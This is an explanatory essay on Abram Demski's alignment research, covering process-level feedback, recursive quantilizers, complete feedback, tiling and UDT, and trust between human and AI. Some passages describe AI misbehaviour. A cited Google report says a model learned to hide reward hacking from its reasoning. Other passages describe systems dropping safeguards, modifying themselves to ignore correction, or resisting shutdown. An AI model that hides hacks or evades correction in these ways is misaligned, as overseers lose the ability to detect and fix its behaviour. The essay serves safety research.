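The last three requirements concern process-level feedback, which is feedback on how a system reached an answer. Demski argues that feedback on answers alone can't rule out some kinds of bad reasoning. For a system with a reward button, as in the AIXI example, the most accurate model of reward is that it comes from the button, but the designers want the system to treat reward as a sign of what people value. Giving more rewards won't correct this, because the unwanted model predicts them better than the intended one. A person who could inspect the system's reasoning could reject the unwanted model directly. When a reader asked for a citation, Demski said he had looked for one and found none.

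He wants this feedback to apply to the whole process, because a part that corrects the rest but can't be corrected itself may be the part that goes wrong. He also wants the system to generalize from the feedback, since nobody can find every bad hypothesis by hand.

Ordinary Bayesian reasoning fails this last requirement. Suppose hypotheses A and B are programs that begin with the same code and have probability 0.2 each, while an unrelated program C has 0.6. Someone finds that A is malicious and deletes it. The remaining probabilities have to add up to 1 again, so each is divided by 0.8:

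$$P(B) = \frac{0.2}{0.8} = 0.25 \qquad P(C) = \frac{0.6}{0.8} = 0.75$$

B has become more probable, even though its resemblance to A is a reason to suspect it. The system needs to judge explicitly which kinds of hypothesis are bad. But if a separate component makes that judgement, the problem of the exempt supervisor returns.

Evan Hubinger strongly agreed that inner alignment requires process-level feedback. He suggested that the overseer could be a human assisted by an earlier version of the system being trained. Demski replied that this might achieve a version of what he wanted, but that he was looking for a theory of how process-level feedback generalizes, with provable limits on the learner's errors.

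Others doubted that the problem was so hard. Steven Byrnes had expected the difficulty to lie in seeing inside the system. He pointed out that human thinking mixes thoughts about things with thoughts about thoughts, so it was not obvious why levels should cause trouble. Demski answered that the levels need not be separated, and that he was trying to design the system one would want even with perfect tools for looking inside. Another reader guessed that a couple of people could solve the problem part-time in a few years, perhaps with a component that reads a log of the system's thoughts and modifies everything, including itself. Demski did not insist that it would take longer, but said the hard part is that hypotheses would have to include claims about how to judge hypotheses, including themselves. An observation that discredits one hypothesis therefore also affects the standing of everything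 its claims supported or counted against, and it is unclear how those changes should work.

Nobody has perfect tools for looking inside a model, and a result from Google suggests why that matters. Google analysed a small training run to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. According to its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions stayed roughly constant, which Google takes as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the earlier drop.

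The link to Demski's agenda is an inference. This kind of pressure is a crude form of process-level feedback, and the model learned to write differently without learning to solve problems honestly. One would expect such a failure when feedback reaches a system's account of its thinking but not the thinking itself. The run was small and not part of any model Google released, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger runs.

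### Quantilizers

Demski worried that his requirements would seem impossible to meet all at once, so he sketched a design that might meet most of them. He built it from quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor had proposed as a way to optimize without fully trusting a value function. A quantilizer takes a value function, a fraction $q$, and a "safe" distribution of actions that are perhaps mediocre but rarely catastrophic. It ranks the actions in that distribution by value and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$.

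The benefit is a limit on risk. Let $c$ be the probability that an action from the safe distribution is catastrophic. In the worst case, the value function is so wrong that every catastrophic action ranks in the top fraction. Then

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) \le \frac{c}{q}$$

Suppose $c = 0.0001$ and $q = 0.01$. Out of a million actions from the safe distribution, about 100 would be catastrophic. The quantilizer picks at random from the best 10,000, and at worst all 100 are among them, so the risk is at most 0.01. Halving $q$ makes the quantilizer optimize harder but doubles this bound.

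### Quantilizers that choose quantilizers

Someone still has to supply a quantilizer's value function, safe distribution and fraction. In the model from *Learning Normativity*, quantilizers choose these as well. Each object in the model, in practice a program or neural network, contains an output such as a plan or a text, a value function, a safe distribution over other objects, and a fraction.

1. Draw three objects at random from the current population.
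2. Take the value function from one, the safe distribution from another and the fraction from the remaining one.
3. Quantilize with these, which produces a new object.
4. Do this many times to form a new population, then start again.

The process stops at a stationary distribution, where another round does not change the probabilities, just as one more shuffle of a well-shuffled pack of cards does not change the odds of any order. The user then draws an object from the final population and takes its output.

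The process has many stationary distributions, most of them useless or dangerous. Which one it reaches depends on the starting population, so the system learns by changing its beliefs about which population to start from. If people reject an object, the system assigns less probability to starting populations that tend to produce it. People can give feedback at any level because they can object to the object's output, its value function or the code it uses to evaluate other objects.

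Demski found two serious faults. The rule that turns feedback into updates is fixed, so the system can't learn to interpret feedback better. The starting population is also poorly supervised. Malicious objects there could select harmless-looking successors with subtle defects and then disappear, leaving nothing in the final population for people to object to. People could remove such objects directly from the starting population, but the system would not generalize from those removals, just as deleting A had no effect on B.

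Demski's *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020), published the next month, tries to repair both faults. The objects are now question-answering systems. People supply an initial safe distribution and an initial value function that takes their feedback literally, and quantilizing with these gives the first generation. The process makes each later generation by drawing two systems from the one before, asking one for a value function and the other for a safe distribution, and quantilizing again. Every generation has access to all the human feedback. If a reviewer marks an answer "weird", the first generation may count this as a complaint, while a later one can use context to infer that the reviewer meant "unusual".

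The design is meant to make the system respond to human feedback while leaving it free to reinterpret that feedback. Feedback takes full literal effect in the first generation, so people can always eliminate a pattern of thought there, including the habit of ignoring feedback. Because separately produced systems judge one another, what is learned from one case of bad reasoning can apply to others.

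The ideal version would need unlimited computing power. For a practical one, Demski borrows from iterated amplification, Paul Christiano's proposal for building stronger systems in stages. At each stage, a human works with the help of the current system, and a new system is trained to match the result. Demski replaces the assisted human with a quantilizer and approximates each generation with a trained model that needs less computing power. This removes a possible limit on the system's abilities, but a human no longer makes the decisions at each stage. After several rounds with too little human data, the system may become sure that people are mistaken and stop responding to their feedback.

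| Requirement | *Learning Normativity* model | *Recursive Quantilizers II* model |
|---|---|---|
| Any piece of feedback may be wrong | Addressed only indirectly | Later generations can discount bad feedback |
| Uncertain feedback | Missing, but easy to add | Assigned to the starting value function |
| Reinterpretable feedback | Failed | Met in the ideal version, at risk in practice |
| No perfect loss function | Largely met by quantilizing | Same method, with a doubtful risk bound |
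| Learning at all levels | Largely met | Kept |
| Sharing between levels | Mostly met | Kept, since each system answers questions about every level |
| Process-level feedback | Mostly met | Kept, with labelled examples of bad code and reasoning |
| Whole-process feedback | Failed at the starting population | Met in the ideal version |
| Generalizing from process feedback | Mostly met, but not for the starting population | Met in the ideal version |

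### Why Demski came to doubt the approach

Demski was already losing confidence in quantilizers when he published the revision, because the bound that makes them attractive weakens with each round. After one round with the numbers above, the risk is at most 0.01. If the result serves as the safe distribution for another round with the same $q$, the bound becomes 0.01/0.01 = 1, which gives no protection. He hoped that each generation might get better at recognizing catastrophes, so that the added risks would shrink fast enough to keep their sum small. For example, if the risk began at 0.01 and halved every round, the total would never exceed 0.02. But he had no argument that the risk would fall this quickly, and the systems themselves would be estimating it.

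Random errors can also compound. A poor value function selects a poor system, which then supplies a value function or safe distribution for the next round, and nothing in the procedure necessarily corrects the error. Many other sets of values may be as coherent as human ones and just as able to sustain themselves. The safe distribution would have to make the process very unlikely to reach any of them, and building such a distribution would require solving much of the alignment problem in advance.

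Demski later suggested starting from a good system, sampling only small changes to it, and stopping when the next step could not be a clear improvement. But he noted that a system might keep its value function intact except for a new preference that its successor's value function be reversed. This change would look small but could be catastrophic a generation later.

Rohin Shah, who summarized both proposals in his *Alignment Newsletter*, questioned whether such strict requirements were necessary. He doubted that people could give good feedback about reasoning at very high levels, and thought an imperfect way of interpreting feedback might be enough, such as the common assumption that people usually choose better options but sometimes err. Demski answered that this assumption works for current systems but would mislead a very capable one wherever errors are more common than correct choices,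 because it implies that the most common choice is always the best. He also said that the system only has to be able to accept feedback at every level, and can generalize from the levels where people provide it.

They disagreed mainly about how far a method has to scale. Shah was content with one that worked far beyond human ability, provided people could notice when it began to fail and replace it, perhaps with help from the systems it had produced. Demski feared that developers would misjudge how capable a system was. GPT-3 could imitate many different people, which suggested to him that it contained more knowledge than any one imitation showed. Shah also worried that early feedback could lock in a bad way of interpreting later feedback. Demski proposed restarting training with all the feedback each time, but admitted this would be impractical. Shah still did not see how this solved the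 problem, and they left the point unresolved.

Perret, Shimi and Collman found none of the proposed solutions to the regress satisfying, but thought a research agenda did not need to have solved it. They added that systems that examine themselves may reach different conclusions about norms.

### From quantilizers to markets

One of Demski's objections to quantilizers was that they don't incorporate the lesson of radical probabilism. Each generation rebuilds its idea of good reasoning from the previous one's principles, with no guarantee that the successive ideas fit together well enough to avoid a Dutch book. Demski's sequence *Pointing at Normativity* follows his work from the 2020 posts through "Four Motivations for Learning Normativity" (2021) to "Complete Feedback" (2024) and "Judgements: Merging Prediction & Evidence" (2025).

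In 2021 Demski answered a complaint, which the reviewers also made, that he had not shown why the requirements mattered for safety. He derived the list in four separate ways, starting from the difficulty of specifying goals, the need to recover from human mistakes, the lack of a theory of process-level feedback, and the wish to extend learning theory beyond logical induction.

By 2024 Demski was working with the market of traders used in logical induction. In reinforcement learning, trainers can supply only rewards and observations, so they can't refute the hypothesis that whatever earns reward is good. Under "complete feedback", trainers can add any trader to the market, including one that computes another trader's bets and cancels them. The system accepts all past feedback, but it need not trust feedback it expects to get later by manipulating people. Demski regards complete feedback as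 necessary for safety but far from sufficient. He had not worked out how to stop a system from treating sincere criticism as corrupt and modifying itself to ignore it.

One reader objected that logical induction concerns beliefs, while a willingness to accept correction concerns desires. If trainers push a system's beliefs away from the truth, the process that keeps those beliefs accurate may circumvent their efforts. Demski replied that beliefs can't be kept so separate from desires, because predictions affect the world once people act on them. When someone else asked him to spell out the mathematics, he agreed that the idea needed a better write-up.

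The 2025 post drops the sharp distinction between prediction and evidence. If Alice buys a share for 40 cents, she predicts that its price will rise. If Bob later pays her 60 cents, his purchase is evidence that she was right, and it is also a new prediction that later trades may confirm or refute. The judge who settles a bet is then a trader with unlimited money, and less trusted sources can move prices less. Demski applies this to training language models. In mathematics, feedback on final answers is reliable, but on questions that are harder to check, a judgement of the answer may be no more trustworthy than the argument for it, so each should be able to correct the other.

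He suggests that philosophical intuitions work in the same way, as real but fallible evidence that other intuitions can overturn. One reader doubted that such a market would arrive at the truth. Proofs eventually settle the bets in mathematics, but the reader argued that only people's initial intuitions can settle them in philosophy, so people who start with different intuitions would reach different conclusions, even on questions that seem to have one right answer.

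## Deciding when one agent can trust another

Complete feedback does not stop a system from modifying itself to ignore later corrections. Since 2024 Demski has concentrated on the broader question of when one agent has good reason to trust another, including its own later self.

After his years at MIRI, he worked independently. In late 2024 he was seeking funding and taking donations through Patreon. In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) he invited people to join him through AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, and worked with four of them from January to April 2025. Grants and donations paid for his research in 2025 and 2026.

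### Tiling

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) wrote *Understanding Trust* for the 2024 meeting of ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. In it, they say that one agent trusts another if it would not choose to modify the other, given the opportunity. Trust in this sense depends on which modifications are possible. For example, an agent might not want to change another's goals but still want to fix its arithmetic.

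A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them is never motivated to change them, so they repeat from one moment to the next like tiles across a floor. A safety rule rarely tiles by itself, because whether an agent keeps the rule depends on how the agent makes decisions. Its way of making decisions has to persist too.

Demski gives four reasons to look for such properties. First, developers need AI systems to keep their safeguards. Even if a system never gets the chance to modify itself, he argues, developers are in effect working against it if it would drop its safeguards when it could. Second, people need to know whether they can trust an AI system or would have cause to wish they had built it differently, which is a version of the alignment problem. Third, a system that trusts people has no incentive to interfere when they decide to correct it or shut it down, a disposition known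 as corrigibility. Fourth, tiling is a test of theories of rational choice, since a theory that recommends switching to another theory is in some sense inconsistent.

### A bet that makes agents want to rewrite themselves

Most existing decision theories fail that test, and a bet that Vladimir Nesov described in 2009 shows why. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If the agent loses the toss, Omega asks it for $100. If the agent wins, Omega pays it $10,000, but only if it would have handed over the $100 after losing. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth

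$$0.5 \times 10{,}000 - 0.5 \times 100 = 4{,}950$$

dollars, and being an agent that refuses is worth nothing.

Now suppose the agent has lost. If it updates on that fact, it sees a choice between giving up $100 and giving up nothing, so it refuses. The two most popular decision theories both advise refusing. Causal decision theory judges an action by what it would cause, and evidential decision theory judges an action by what it would be evidence for. Yet before the toss, the same agent would want to be one that pays, and it would rewrite itself accordingly if it could, so its way of deciding does not tile. LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* warns that AI systems with this inconsistency have an incentive to modify themselves, which is inherently risky.

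Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, avoids the problem. A UDT agent evaluates every action from its prior, so even after a loss it still counts the $10,000, and it pays. It has no reason to rewrite itself beforehand because it will already do what its earlier self would have wanted.

Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, chooses the response to each situation separately, which can fail when the responses have to match. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second try. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for one of each. If it thinks its other choice is red with probability $q$, green is worth $10(1-q)$ and red is worth $5q$. It therefore presses red whenever $q$ is above two thirds, even though two greens would pay twice as much as two reds. Dai fixed this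 in UDT 1.1, which chooses a single policy for all situations.

### A theorem about self-trust

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied tiling in agents that must prove an action meets some standard before taking it. Löb's theorem limits how far such an agent can rely on the proofs of a successor that reasons the same way. Stuart Armstrong soon observed that this obstacle doesn't arise for agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not prove that such agents tile. Demski and colleagues sought to prove this for UDT, and offered their proofs as sketches for others to develop.

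Under UDT 1.1, any policy that involves an agent rewriting itself is worth no more than a policy of behaving the same way without the rewriting. This requires only the assumption that the world responds to what an agent does and not to how it decides. But we learn little about trust from this result, because UDT 1.1 settles every action in advance with one large calculation.

Real agents have to do new thinking as situations arise. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore proposed that a theory of trust must allow for an agent that cannot predict in detail what the other agent will do. This is the Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Vingean reflection is the problem of trusting the other agent anyway, based on more abstract facts such as how it makes decisions. Demski notes that reflective oracles do not help with this problem because they let an agent look ahead to the result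 of any computation, including its own.

UDT 1.0 is better suited to the problem because it leaves later choices open. The main theorem is that, under certain assumptions, an agent using UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

| Assumption | What it requires | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | Each modification changes the response to one other situation and cannot force further modifications | Retraining or rewriting the whole agent |
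| Fine-grained fairness | Making a modification is worth the same as pretending to make it and then behaving that way anyway | A world that rewards or punishes the rewiring itself |
| Action coordination | The best response to the other situation, judged alone, is also part of the best pair of responses | Cases like the two buttons |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though not which actions this will produce | An agent that suspects a fault in its own code |
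| Faith in joint argmax | The agent values "whatever my calculation picks" at least as highly as the best pair of actions | An agent unsure how good its future choices will be |
| Logical omniscience (implicit) | The agent already knows everything that follows from its beliefs | Any real computer |

The coin case shows how the proof works. Before the toss, the agent considers rewiring itself to pay if it loses. By fairness, this is worth the same as pretending to rewire itself and paying anyway. That combination can't be worth more than the best available pair of actions, one now and one after losing. The remaining assumptions tell the agent that its later self will choose its half of the best pair without any rewiring. In symbols, let $a_m$ be the modification, $\hat a_m$ the pretence and $\bar a$ the later action that the modification would force. Then

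$$E(u \mid a_m) = E(u \mid \hat a_m, \bar a) \le \max_{a,\,a'} E(u \mid a, a') \le \max_a E(u \mid a)$$

where $u$ is utility, $a$ is any action now that is not a self-modification, and $a'$ is any later action.

The agent in this theorem trusts its later self because it knows how that self decides, without knowing what it will decide. But Demski and colleagues admit that faith in joint argmax nearly breaks the Vingean principle. They compare this faith to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They expect later theorems can loosen the limits on self-modification, though perhaps not remove them, because an agent that changes itself permanently will never have seen all the consequences.

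An unsigned follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, proves that the argument tolerates some error. If the agent's faith in its future choice is off by at most $\varepsilon$, no modification can look better than the best ordinary action by more than $\varepsilon$. It also gives conditions under which a learning agent's average error shrinks to zero. But without further assumptions about how the agent's choices are related, the agent must explore to guarantee the best outcome, and exploration fails in cases like that of the would-be security guard.

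### Agents that have not finished thinking

Dropping omniscience causes a deeper problem for UDT. The theory relies on what an agent would have chosen from its prior, and a limited agent's prior is very poor. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has done almost no computation at that point.

Another version of Omega's bet suggests how UDT might cope. Suppose the coin is biased, every bias is equally likely, and the agent watches some practice tosses first. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, UDT uses them as evidence. With the sums above, it pays unless the chance of losing exceeds 100/101, or about 99%. If Omega instead bases the chance of a prize on how often the agent would pay across every sequence of practice tosses it might have seen, UDT pays whatever tosses it sees. So UDT already learns from evidence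 unless it has a reason not to, and Demski and colleagues want it to treat the results of its own calculations the same way.

They do not yet know how to achieve this. In 2023 Demski and Martín Soto found conditions that allow a form of UDT for logical inductors, but the form was not very good and did not lead to a tiling theorem. Sam Eisenstat, a longtime colleague of Demski's, proposed a modified logical inductor whose changes of belief count as Bayesian updates on its own future prices. His conditions are still too weak, because they also permit an agent that is certain its beliefs will never change.

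Demski's paper for ILIAD 2025, "Communication & Trust", removes a different simplification. The earlier paper treated self-modifications as a separate class of actions that always worked and had known effects. In the new one, the agent gives every action some probability of disrupting its own computation. An ordinary action can therefore also change the agent. For example, a robot climbing a ladder might fall and damage its processor. Demski considers the paper an incremental improvement. In *Research Reflections* (2025), he traces it to a conversation with Garrabrant that spring, after which Garrabrant's work on finite factored sets began to seem urgent to him, not just interesting. He also found that he and his usual colleagues were converging on shared ideas after years of diverging.

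### What counts as a fair test

Some of Demski's friends still reject UDT, and he wrote *Coherent Care* (February 2026) partly with them in mind. He disagrees with the view that UDT and its rivals can be reconciled because they answer different questions, with UDT choosing the best policy and its rivals the best action. He contrasts an "advice stance", where the question is what to tell someone already in a given situation, with a "design stance", where the question is what decision procedure to build. On the design stance, a decision problem has to specify what happens under any given procedure.

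Demski calls a problem calibrated for an agent if the agent's beliefs match what happens. He thinks it wrong to fault a decision theory for doing badly on a problem that gives the agent false beliefs. In the Smoking Lesion problem, for example, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Causal decision theory recommends smoking. An agent that knows it follows that theory would smoke with or without the lesion, so the statistics about other smokers do not apply to it.

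Demski argues that UDT does best by one reasonable definition of calibration, because its agents earn more on average. In his main example, there are two transparent boxes, and Omega fills the large one only if the agent, on seeing it full, would leave the money in the small one. Demski writes that UDT leaves the small box even when the large one is empty. A reader objected that an agent could do equally well by leaving the small box only when the large one is full. The reader is right about this version, because Omega's decision doesn't depend on what the agent would do on seeing the large box empty. Demski's conclusion does hold in variants where Omega also considers that case. He thinks another definition of calibration, which favours agents that update, also captures something real.

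He concedes that UDT has a drawback too. Its rivals need only the agent's current beliefs, but UDT also needs a prior, and nobody knows what a real agent's prior is or which mathematical truths it should contain. This is especially a problem for trust between people and AI systems, because they may not describe the world with the same concepts.

That difficulty helps explain Demski's interest in "Condensation", Eisenstat's ILIAD 2025 paper, which offers a theory of concepts. Its mathematics extends John Wentworth's work on why different minds might arrive at the same abstractions, though Eisenstat disagrees with some of Wentworth's philosophy. Demski hopes to describe agents in a framework that also represents the reasons for choosing one set of concepts over another. Notions such as agency and corrigibility might then keep their meaning when a system's picture of the world changes.

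### Human progress and AI progress as two inductors

In his most recent project, Demski sets UDT aside. He and Anson Berns use one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent AI progress, and they ask when the first should trust the second.

Their criterion comes from "Deference Done Better", a philosophy paper about relying on experts. According to that paper, deferring to an expert means preferring to base any decision on the expert's opinions instead of one's own. For a person and an AI system, this amounts to a condition on every quantity $X$ and every threshold $t$:

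$$E_{\text{human}}\big[X \mid E_{\text{AI}}[X] \ge t\big] \ge t$$

Let $X$ be the net benefit of building a dam. Under the trust criterion, people who learn only that the AI system expects $X$ to be at least zero should also expect $X$ to be at least zero. They therefore expect no loss from building the dam whenever the system favours it. The same condition applied to $-X$ covers cases where the system is against building, so people should be willing to let the system decide. Berns has focused on showing where proposed ways of building trust fail the criterion, and Demski on showing where they meet it.

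Demski used to think AI models were worse than useless for this kind of mathematics, because they produced good-looking answers at the expense of correct ones. In *What comes with cheap math?* (2026), he describes two months of work done mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which he asked to check everything in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. He felt he could now keep making progress indefinitely, but wasn't confident that the work went faster than it would have by hand.

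Lean can check that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem matches its English description or that the model resembles the world. Demski had not read the Lean proofs or even the formal statements of the theorems. He asked the AI whether the formal statements matched the claims, which several times exposed large gaps, and he expected that more remained. He released the chats and summaries, with a warning about their quality, so that others could join in, and began rewriting the results by hand to make sure he understood them.

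Even if the theorems are right, Demski sees large gaps between the model and reality. Its agents are not updateless, so they would refuse to pay Omega. The model also leaves out self-fulfilling prophecies, such as a forecast of a bank's failure that causes the failure. It addresses outer alignment but not inner alignment.

### The objection from relevance

Demski accepts much of the case against this research. In *Seeking Collaborators*, he wrote that tiling results were far from offering developers advice that was not already obvious. He could imagine someone solving the problem for agents with limited computation without learning much about when people can trust AI. He knew of no other past tiling researcher who still worked on the subject, and he attributed the shortage of researchers partly to expectations about how soon powerful AI will arrive.

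By contrast, Arb Research estimated in its 2025 review of technical AI safety that more than 500 people, most of them at AI companies, were adjusting models' outputs through further training. The reviewers list a separate research area, next to agent foundations, on the danger that an aligned system could modify itself into an unaligned one. They say the aim is to develop enough theory for AI systems to preserve their goals when they modify themselves. The review helps classify this work but doesn't show how promising it is, because the reviewers were not specialists and spent only about two hours on each entry.

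Demski replies that a safety technique is only as good as the argument that it works. He writes in a MATS research description that this argument can't rest on observations alone, because intelligent agents can break otherwise reliable patterns, often on purpose. This is a good reason to want a theory of trust, but it doesn't show that tiling theorems will provide one in time. The theorem in *Understanding Trust* applies to an agent with an explicit prior and utility function, and today's language models have neither. The two-inductor model assumes less about how agents make decisions, so it is a more plausible route to practical advice.

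He has also tried to save time by guessing what advice a finished theory would give. In January 2026 he wrote up the research he would do if he worked directly with language models, and within a week he found someone interested in trying experiments. He describes this work as more speculative than the theory but closer to current systems.

One reader of *Seeking Collaborators* proposed an easier goal, which was to prove safety assuming that the top level of the learning algorithm stays fixed while the system it produces becomes very powerful. Demski asked how anyone would become confident that such a system was not improving itself without limit. If nobody understands the algorithm that training has produced, he argued, nobody can rule out agents inside it with their own views on self-improvement. He added that proofs about what the system eventually converges to would not provide that confidence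 either, because any interesting learner would take too long to converge. The reader expected that good enough guarantees would keep such inner agents contained and asked whether Demski had a specific reason to doubt it, but the exchange ended there.
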